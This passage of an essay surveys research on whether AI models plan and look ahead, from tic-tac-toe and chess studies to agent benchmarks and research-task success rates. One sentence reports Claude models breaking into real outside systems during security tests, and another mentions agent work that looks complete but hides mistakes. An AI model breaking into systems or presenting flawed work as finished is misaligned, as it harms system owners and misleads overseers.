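| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Several models did slightly better when tic-tac-toe was disguised as picking three numbers that add up to 15, perhaps because adding three numbers is easier for them than finding lines on a text board. If they were only recalling tic-tac-toe positions, they should have done worse in every disguise.

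However, a model that recognises the disguised game can still rely on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of its reasoning summaries in every version, so its perfect scores could come from memory or reasoning. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are better evidence of reasoning. When the total was 30, the model named the game in only 26% of its summaries, yet chose a best move 99% of the time. It may sometimes have recognised the game without naming it, but memory of familiar boards is unlikely to explain play that good.

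Rada and Lisý's claim that the disguises left performance largely unchanged holds for the strongest models but not for Flash Lite or Qwen 3.5, whose error rates rose to nearly 30% in the river story. The story uses the same numbers and total as the version in which they made almost no errors, so neither poor memory nor poor arithmetic can fully explain the rise. The two models probably misinterpreted the rules or failed to pick them out from the details of the story.

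Two other studies suggest that familiarity still matters. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the four games from TTT-Bench. Reasoning before answering made the model much more accurate at ordinary tic-tac-toe, but in the three variants it helped little or even lowered accuracy. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes a test where models had to name the winner of a finished game, sometimes under a reversed rule such as "four in a row loses". Reversing the rule lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 95% to 90% and the average across all models from 69% to 59%. Unlike PlyBench's disguises, a reversed rule makes the familiar answer wrong.

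### What practice at tic-tac-toe changes inside a model

Researchers can also look for strategy in a model's activations. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small open models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe positions. Each model wrote some reasoning and then a move, and the training rewarded moves that were legal, in the right format and correct according to minimax.

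The largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 8% of positions before training and 76% after. In a separate run, Nagar and Tan kept some positions, along with all their rotations and mirror images, out of the training data. The model scored 72% on those and 73% on the ones it had trained on, so the improvement did not come from memorising boards.

They then used probes to see which facts about the game they could read from the model's activations. The probes were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1 both before any training and afterwards. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether the player could force a win or had to block, scored 0.69 before and 0.68 after. The model had become far better at the game, but its activations showed no clearer sign of the ideas a person would use to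 explain good play.

The model was also less consistent than we would expect if it understood the game. It chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time when Nagar and Tan rotated or mirrored a board. Its score fell from 76% to 50% when they drew the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words. They conclude that the training taught the model to rely more on information stated explicitly in the prompt, not to reason about strategy.

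That conclusion may be stronger than the probe results support. The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss anything it worked out later, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. An intervention showed that the model does use the details of the board. Nagar and Tan took pairs of almost identical boards with different best moves and copied late-layer activations from the model's run on one board into its run on the other, at the point where the model gives its answer. In 66 of 100 pairs, the model switched to the best move for the board the activations came from. Activations from an unrelated board had this effect in only 12.

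The written reasoning does not settle the matter either. In one example, the model wrote that the board had two Os and a single empty square. Both statements were false, yet it then chose one of the best moves, so the move was not based on the position it had described.

These are very small models, and the trained one still misses the best move in about a quarter of positions. Nagar and Tan do not extend their findings to leading models. A model that never loses at tic-tac-toe must have some way of handling every fork, but nobody has yet run the same probes on such a model.

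### Thirty losses at Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), or more than 800 million times as many as tic-tac-toe. A model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of them. Good players set up threats many moves in advance.

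Rada and Lisý tested only their three frontier models on it. Each played ten games against a program that moved at random and ten against one that used Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays out random continuations of the current position, 5,000 in this case, and devotes more of them to moves that have done well so far. It plays strongly but not perfectly.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 won every game against the random player, in 5 or 6 moves on average. They lost every game against the tree search. GLM-5.2 lasted 6 moves on average, GPT-5.4 lasted 11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lasted 14. If both sides play perfectly, the first player wins with the 41st disc, so a good defender can hold out for about 20 moves.

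Ten games is a small sample, but losing all ten is enough to rule out anything close to equality. A model that won a quarter of its games would lose ten in a row about 6% of the time, and one that won half would do so about once in a thousand attempts. The models moved first in half the games, so they started those in a winning position and still lost.

The losses are a much less clear guide to how people would do against the same models. Rada and Lisý describe Connect Four as simple enough for a casual player to master, but they report no human results against the tree search, and a program that examines 5,000 continuations per move will rarely miss a simple threat. As in the Atari chess match, the language models were playing a program designed to search.

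The models that lost to a tree search are strong players compared with other language models. Doroshenko reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on Game Arena's Connect Four leaderboard in March 2026, almost 200 points ahead of the previous leader. In an earlier tournament, Ramp Labs' *Which Language Model Masters Connect Four?*, GPT-5 at high effort won all 14 games against other models. These were the leading models of early 2026, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 may do better against a tree search.

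Poor look-ahead is a plausible cause. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a similar game in which pieces don't drop, open models seldom wrote out more than two or three moves ahead and hardly used the deeper lines when choosing a move. But a model could also lose at Connect Four because it misreads a column or overlooks an immediate threat, and PlyBench's results don't distinguish between these causes.

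Rada and Lisý did not score individual moves at Connect Four because they judged the game too large to do this easily. However, some fast programs solve the game exactly, including one by Pascal Pons that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* uses as a judge. The three models made only about 310 moves in their 30 lost games. Checking each move with such a program would show when a model first gave away a won or drawn position, and how many moves away the resulting loss was.

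## Whether game-playing networks look ahead

The models that lost every Connect Four game to a tree search may not have looked far enough ahead. Some critics go further and claim that a network that only predicts moves can't look ahead at all, because it learns which moves usually follow which positions and contains no search. Whether they are right depends on where the looking ahead is supposed to happen.

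- Outside search: an ordinary program generates moves and replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to.
- Written look-ahead: the model writes out moves and replies as text before it answers, and can draw on that text when it chooses.
- Internal look-ahead: the network represents later moves in its activations during a single pass, and they affect the move it chooses now.

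A system can have any of these without the others. Only internal look-ahead is hard to detect, because it leaves no visible record of the lines considered.

### A grandmaster rating without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to replace an engine's search with training, and their network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, which would take one copy of the engine about 24 years of continuous work. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position's FEN and a move.

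To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the opponent's replies. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required finding every move of the solution. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, solved 95.6% with a tree search but only 56.1% when its move-choosing network played alone. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers.

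The network works from a FEN, which doesn't record earlier positions, so it can't anticipate a draw by repetition, and the researchers' program has to check for one before each move. The network can also fail to finish games it is winning. Every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning in training, so the network didn't learn to prefer mate in three to mate in five, and it may switch between plans without completing either. When its top five moves all score above 99%, the program runs Stockfish and may play that engine's choice instead. The network's rating therefore reflects a little help from an engine that does search, in positions that are already won.

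Playing strength alone does not show that the network looks ahead. Stockfish found the training values by searching, but a network could learn to reproduce them without searching itself. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking a king and a queen at once usually wins, without representing the king's escape and the capture of the queen.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared networks of equal size but different depths. Networks with 2 layers solved 55% of a smaller puzzle set, compared with 80% for 8 layers and 81% for 16. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. The researchers suggest that deeper networks may carry out more steps of a search-like computation, but the extra layers could equally help a network recognise more complicated patterns.

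In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. It found the best move in 56% of 10,000 unseen puzzle positions, while copying the move from the most similar training position succeeded in 19% of them. When the researchers changed one piece so that a different move became best, the model found the new move 40% of the time, compared with 7% for copying. The model does more than recall similar boards, but these tests also don't show whether it represents the moves that follow.

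### Finding a future move inside Leela

The best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search, using only the network that proposes moves. Even without search, this network has a Lichess rating above 2600. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Like the newer Leela network inside QUEEN, it has a separate set of activations for each square.

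In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook move to h4. No piece goes to h4 on the first move. If the network chooses the knight move because it has found the rook move, the activations for h4 should affect that choice.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a solution that includes at least the opponent's reply and a follow-up. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for those. They also discarded the ones Leela itself got wrong, because a network that misses the solution may not represent it anywhere. That left about 22,500 puzzles.

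Their main method, activation patching, is an intervention that copies activations from one position into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct first move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
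4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the correct move's log odds fall.

For a move with probability p, the log odds are:

`log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))`

At layer 10, replacing the activations of the follow-up move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, which were bound to matter. Those effects averaged only 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

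The order in which squares mattered also fits with looking ahead. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the follow-up's destination in the middle layers, and the first move's destination in the late layers. The researchers found part of the mechanism in the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's. Deleting that link, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

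Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the information that the rook heads carried from its destination square. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the matching heads this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network therefore seems to use what a piece could do after a move that nobody has played yet.

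Finally, they trained a probe to predict the follow-up move's destination from the network's activations, given the first move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network. As with the board probes, this accuracy alone shows only that the information is present, and the evidence that the network uses it comes from the patching results.

### Look-ahead or an elaborate pattern

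Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so their results do not show how often Leela uses it. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. Interfering with the reply's own square had little effect, which is strange if the network works through the line one move at a time. The researchers suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles.

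A sceptic could also argue that Leela has learned one large pattern, in which a knight can be sacrificed on g6 and a rook can reach h4. Interfering with h4 would then disrupt the pattern even if the network never represented a sequence of moves. The rook and knight heads are some evidence against this, because they suggest that the network has a general way of working out what a moved piece can do next.

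*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network on longer solutions. It describes look-ahead to the "seventh" move, which is the player's own fourth, because it counts each side's moves separately, starting with the move about to be played. A probe could read that move's destination from the network with low accuracy, though still better than from an untrained network. The attention head that carried information back from the follow-up did the same for later moves when their squares were related in a similar way. This reuse would be less likely if the network had merely stored many separate patterns.

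Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two good lines. Interfering with the follow-up in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is evidence that the network weighs alternatives, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz concludes that the results can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

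The distinction may be partly a matter of degree. A network that combines general knowledge of how pieces move into a line it has never seen does something useful that a fixed list of patterns can't, but it doesn't do what an engine does. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculations behind different candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that they ran largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, a move that a simple program would have found by trying every legal move. The network gave it a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture at 36%. The researchers attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern.

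### Solutions that the last layers discard

Leela's mistakes do not always mean it failed to look ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 difficult examples, which they called forgotten puzzles. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

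Jenner and colleagues' tests, repeated on these puzzles, showed the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could identify the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. The last layers seemed to discard the solution because they favoured safer moves. About 87% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and in most cases the network played a quiet move instead.

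To test this explanation, the researchers edited the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed, but it failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safety does help in some positions. The network can find a winning line and then not play it, much as some of Balogh and Jelasity's networks reported the board correctly and still made illegal moves.

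This weakens any argument that a bad move shows a missing ability. But it doesn't show that the ability is present whenever a network plays a bad move, because the researchers chose puzzles where a layer had already found the answer and the network played the rest of the line correctly once it got there.

Maia is a chess network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that as the rating setting rises, the attention layers with the most effect on knight forks lie deeper in the network. That would fit a longer calculation at higher skill, but a knight fork is also a pattern that players can recognise on sight.

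### A language model that searches

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested outside search and written look-ahead in the same model. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and uses the design of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on text about four board games: chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. It can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the value of each, and write the position that results from a given move.

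The model needs to update the board accurately after each move because one error would make the later positions in a line wrong too. In chess, it wrote the new FEN correctly almost every time for puzzle positions and 99.6% of the time for randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play.

For outside search, a program ran a tree search using the model's estimates instead of random continuations. In chess, the model also supplied the legal moves and the new positions, so the program didn't need a chess engine. Each simulation in the table follows one sequence of moves from the current position and evaluates the position it reaches.

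| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

These ratings are on a scale for fast games, and Schultz and colleagues warn that the searching versions would be too slow to play at that speed. The gains from search are still clear, and they were larger in Connect Four, where 100 simulations raised the model's rating by 244 points and 1,000 raised it by about 400. The Connect Four losses of general models therefore do not show a limit on what this type of network can do with suitable training and a program to direct the search.

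To teach the model to look ahead in writing, the researchers trained it further on search trees written as text. Each tree began with a few promising moves, continued with the best replies and worked back to a final choice. The model could then write such a tree without a program directing it, and it played better when asked for a larger tree. In one position, it first gave the highest value to a move to d6. After writing out the replies, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

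This is a direct counterexample to the idea that predicting the next token rules out search, because the tokens the model predicts are the steps of a search. But the model had to learn the procedure from examples that the researchers built with Stockfish's help, and it can't hold a conversation. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to search, but not whether ordinary training has taught a chatbot anything similar.

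### Is a chatbot's written analysis real calculation?

Reasoning models also write about moves and replies before they answer. If this text helps them choose moves, more of it should improve their play. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its turns at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. The share of turns on which it chose Stockfish's top move rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. On the public leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is also rated much higher at high effort than at medium.

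These models had access to the current board, so they did not need the extra text to replay the game. But they may have used some of it to read the board more carefully or to check that a move was legal, neither of which is look-ahead.

A more specific test is whether a model can foresee what happens after its move. Bhaskar and colleagues asked models for the best move and the expected continuation, then used Stockfish to check every move in that continuation. As before, a move is sound if it lowers the winning chances of the side playing it by less than 10 percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other two.

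| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Whole line sound when first move is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 67% |

These results are for 1,000 tactical puzzles, in which the point of the first move often becomes clear only later. When the two stronger models chose the correct first move, they also gave a sound continuation about four times in five. A model that chose moves only because they looked familiar would have no obvious way to do that. However, a model may choose a move first and calculate the continuation afterwards, in which case the calculation would be real but would not explain the choice.

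Some smaller models do seem to write justifications for moves they already favor. Sha and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, and versions of it they had trained further, with and without written reasoning on tic-tac-toe and three variants. In 21 of 24 comparisons, reasoning made a model's choices less varied, often without making them more accurate. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference, which its own text then reinforces. The study of open models mentioned in the Connect Four section similarly found that the models hardly used the deeper lines of play they wrote.

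The leading reasoning models probably calculate in their written analysis at least some of the time, because it is otherwise hard to explain why they play better with extra effort and write sound continuations. The negative results come from smaller or open models. Still, an analysis full of moves and replies may not have determined the move that follows it.

### From Leela to a general chatbot

Specialised networks that predict moves can also look ahead. In some difficult positions, Leela's network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose its current one, though this internal look-ahead is short and unreliable. A language model trained on games can carry out a search in text. Leela's developers trained its networks to match the results of a tree search, but internal planning does not seem to depend on such training. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies that found planning inside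 networks that learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, by reinforcement learning without a tree search to copy.

Much less is known about internal look-ahead in general chatbots. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could partly predict a language model's later tokens from its activations, but that work did not focus on whether those representations affect the token the model is currently writing. They leave open whether language models look ahead. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who surveyed 84 groups of chess studies, list explicit planning among the less explored subjects.

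To close the gap, researchers would need an open language model that plays reasonable chess without writing any analysis. They could choose puzzles that it solves but a smaller model from the same family does not, then repeat the patching experiment. They would have to change the prompt, because information can pass between any two squares in Leela, while the computation at each token in a language model can use only the text up to that point. One solution is to print the board twice, with one token per square, and patch the second copy, where every token comes after a complete board.

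If patching the destination square of the follow-up move lowered the probability of the correct first move much more than patching other squares did, that would be evidence that the model looks ahead. To test whether the model is instead recognizing a familiar pattern, the researchers could add a distant piece that leaves the pattern intact but refutes the combination. A model that relies on the pattern would still play the sacrifice.

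A second experiment could test whether a reasoning model uses the look-ahead it writes out. The researchers would stop the model partway through its analysis, change one of the opponent's replies so that a good line appears to fail, and let the model continue. If it abandons the move or corrects the false reply, the analysis is part of how it chooses. If it plays the same move without addressing the change, the text was probably a justification for a move it had already chosen.

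The main obstacle to the first experiment is finding a suitable model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would have been a natural choice, but its weights are not public, and the open models that Dynomight tested in 2024 played too badly. Researchers could train an open model on chess first, but they would then have to check that the training had not created the look-ahead they hoped to find.

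## Whether failure at games predicts failure at other planning

If a chatbot chooses its chess moves without looking ahead, that would show it can't plan a software project or a break-in only if ability at games is related to ability at other planning. Researchers can test this by comparing many models' scores on games and other planning tasks, by training a model on games to see what else improves, or by comparing one model's play with its other work.

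### Chess scores beside general ability

Epoch AI sees little broader significance in chess, but thinks its Chess Puzzles benchmark plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. These figures can't be fairly compared with the much lower correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability in people, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample that mixes old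 and new models therefore produces high correlations, much as height and vocabulary are correlated among children in a school.

The table sets Epoch AI's index values beside ratings from the public chess leaderboard, most of them at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Released | Capability index | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 129 | −53 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147 | 1334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 146 | 345 |
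| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 150 | 1430 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153 | 1963 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 154 | 1072 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 155 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 156 | 1148 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 159 | 378 |

Across these nine models, the rank correlation between the chess rating and the index is 0.33. Without GPT-4o it drops to 0.05, so nearly all of the relationship comes from one old model that scores low on both measures. Google's three models improve on both measures together. Among OpenAI's models from o3 onwards, the chess rating mostly falls as the index rises.

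Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the leaderboard's forfeit rule severely lowers the rating of a model like GPT-5.5, which often makes illegal moves. Chess Puzzles requires only one move and leaves plenty of room to reason, so its scores may follow the index more closely. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists it as one of the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the index, so a little of the correlation is built in.

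There is some evidence that models' scores on chess puzzles are related to their scores on practical work in particular. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* treats two benchmarks as similar if models score about equally well on both, relative to other models. Three methods of grouping 27 benchmarks all put Chess Puzzles with tests of software engineering, command-line work, website building and other economically useful tasks, and not with competition mathematics. The author's best guess is that these tasks all need reasoning over several steps. But for many pairs of benchmarks, only a few models had scores on both, and the author has little confidence that the groups will last.

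Even a solid correlation between failure at games and failure at other planning could have two explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the explanation "deep" if one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and "contingent" if developers work separately on many abilities because customers want all of them. A single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores, which fits both explanations. A second, much weaker dimension distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at operating computers and less good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code.

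If the contingent explanation is right, a model may play chess badly only because its developer did not work on chess. OpenAI's recent models, which got worse at chess while their general scores improved, fit this explanation.

### What practice at games improves

Training experiments can separate cause from correlation better than a table of scores can. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small open models on mathematics problems and three games: tic-tac-toe, Who's the Spy (a party game of describing words and voting), and matrix games, in which a player picks an action from a table of payoffs. They then tested the models on exam questions, social reasoning and writing sentences from given words. The table shows results for the larger model, with about seven billion parameters. The game scores are success rates over 100 rounds, and the last column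 averages the four general tests.

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Matrix games | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 54.6 | 53.4 |
| Mathematics only | 31 | 39 | 58.4 | 52.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 78 | 57 | 49.8 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and all three games | 36 | 49 | 57.8 | 57.4 |

Lyu and colleagues report that adding games to mathematics training raised the general average from 42.0 to 57.4. However, the four scores they list for the model trained only on mathematics average 52.5, so the gain is about 5 points instead of 15. The model trained on both scored only 4 points higher than the untrained model.

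Practice at tic-tac-toe raised the model's score on matrix games by 17 points, more than chance would usually produce. Its mathematics score fell by about 5 points, which could be chance. The combined training gave the best general average but left the model slightly worse at tic-tac-toe than before any training, so its general improvement can't have come from playing that game better.

*GIFT* is weak evidence about whether skill at games transfers to other planning, because none of its four general tests requires a long plan. It shows that a little practice at one game can help with another, so a model's failure at tic-tac-toe could be some evidence about related games. The experiment gives no reason to think that this failure also predicts failure at managing a project.

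### GPT-6 Astra in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come with no explanation of their rules or goals. A model has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as success, then plan how to achieve it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested it on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

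ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, had a best score of 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed the older parts. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

Reasoning effort had little effect once the software preserved the model's earlier work. Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the first. Much of its apparent weakness at planning came from losing what it had already worked out. A chess model has the same kind of problem when it must reconstruct the board on every turn.

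Astra's notes included a shorthand for the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls, and the player's position and direction on a given turn. These notes are fairly close to the lasting, updatable record of particular entities that Marcus wants from a world model, although they are text the model writes rather than a built-in component.

The same model still occasionally makes illegal moves in chess, so a model can make such errors and still learn an unfamiliar game and plan efficiently in it.

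Playing chess well does not guarantee this ability either. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, reached a rating of 2071 in Bhaskar and colleagues' games, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI compares that with Astra's 99.9%. Astra's 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison, because OpenAI attributes the higher score to settings that it mentions only for Astra.

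ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games always respond to an action in the same way and have definite endings, unlike most real projects. But models have carried out long sequences of actions outside games. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, in runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

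### Repeated practice at Earthborne Rangers

Models did much worse at a different board game, Earthborne Rangers, at least at first. The player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and pursues objectives over several in-game days. Epoch AI chose it because it is long, obscure enough that a model can't rely on having seen many games of it, and mostly text, so poor vision matters little. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch AI used.

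Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports results as of July 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which played the game up to 30 times. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their games would count and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives.

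The models' main tactical problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck is empty, so losing cards shortens the day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round to fatigue, and expert play loses about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds a day, compared with about 15 for the expert. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst.

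Gemini 3.1 Pro's faultless tic-tac-toe and strong chess would have been poor predictors of its performance at Earthborne Rangers. The models' failure at that game was better evidence of a planning problem than an illegal chess move is, because they had the rulebook, repeated practice and somewhere to keep notes.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. In one setting, by October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, while other leading models completed two or three more.

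Some of the first jump came from a single card. Astra exploited it to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of the planning the group wanted to test. The gains by Opus 5.5 are better evidence of learning, because they come from comparing the same model with more and less practice.

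### Uneven results in research work

Games are still a substitute for the tasks people worry about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled between March and October 2026, to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If success differs this much among jobs inside one company, a chess rating is unlikely to be a good predictor of success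 at any of them.

Some of the rise since March may not be due to better models, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, as OpenAI warns in remarks reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The same choices could partly explain the gaps between types of work. Still, agents complete a third of tasks that last most of a working day, which is hard to reconcile with yosefk's prediction that language models would never manage large code bases because they couldn't track chess pieces.

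### Exact state, small errors and an opponent

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that chess reveals something important, because it combines three difficulties that a puzzle or an office task without an opponent can hide. First, a long plan depends on knowing the current situation exactly. A programmer who is wrong about which version of a file is live can ruin hours of otherwise sensible work, much as a player who is wrong about where a bishop stands can ruin a good attack. Second, even infrequent errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. Third, an opponent looks for mistakes, so even a rare one may decide the outcome.

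The point about accumulation is partly right. A rough check against OpenAI's figures shows that success rates fall on longer tasks, but less than they would if errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work and any error ruined the task. Under those assumptions, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. If three and six hours are taken as the middle of the two ranges, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks predicts 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. In March the same calculation predicted 5%, and the actual rate was 13%.

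Longer tasks are harder, but less so than this simple model implies. This may be because researchers delegate long tasks only when they look easy. The agents may also notice and repair some errors, whereas a chess player can't undo the loss of a queen.

Repair makes a large difference. If a model errs on a share p of its steps and catches a share d of those errors in time to fix them, its chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is:

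`(1 − p(1 − d))^n`

If the error rate per step, p, is 1% and nothing is checked, a 500-step task succeeds less than 1% of the time. If checks catch 95% of the errors, it succeeds 78% of the time. The formula again assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands the task may miss its own errors when it checks its work, because the same misunderstanding affects the check. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

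The point about opponents depends on what they can see and do. Both chess players see the whole board and reply after every move, so a bad move is exposed at once. Someone attacking a computer system may have many attempts while the defender notices few of them. A method that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. But if the first failure raises an alarm, this is closer to chess, and the sceptic's argument is strong.

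### Notes, code and chess engines

Most people use records and tools when they plan something difficult, and so do most AI agents. An agent that can run code could use a chess library to store the board and list the legal moves, which would prevent illegal moves. It could also download the chess engine Stockfish and play better than any human. Tournament rules forbid this kind of help, but most employers don't, and someone using an agent to plan a crime would be unlikely to.

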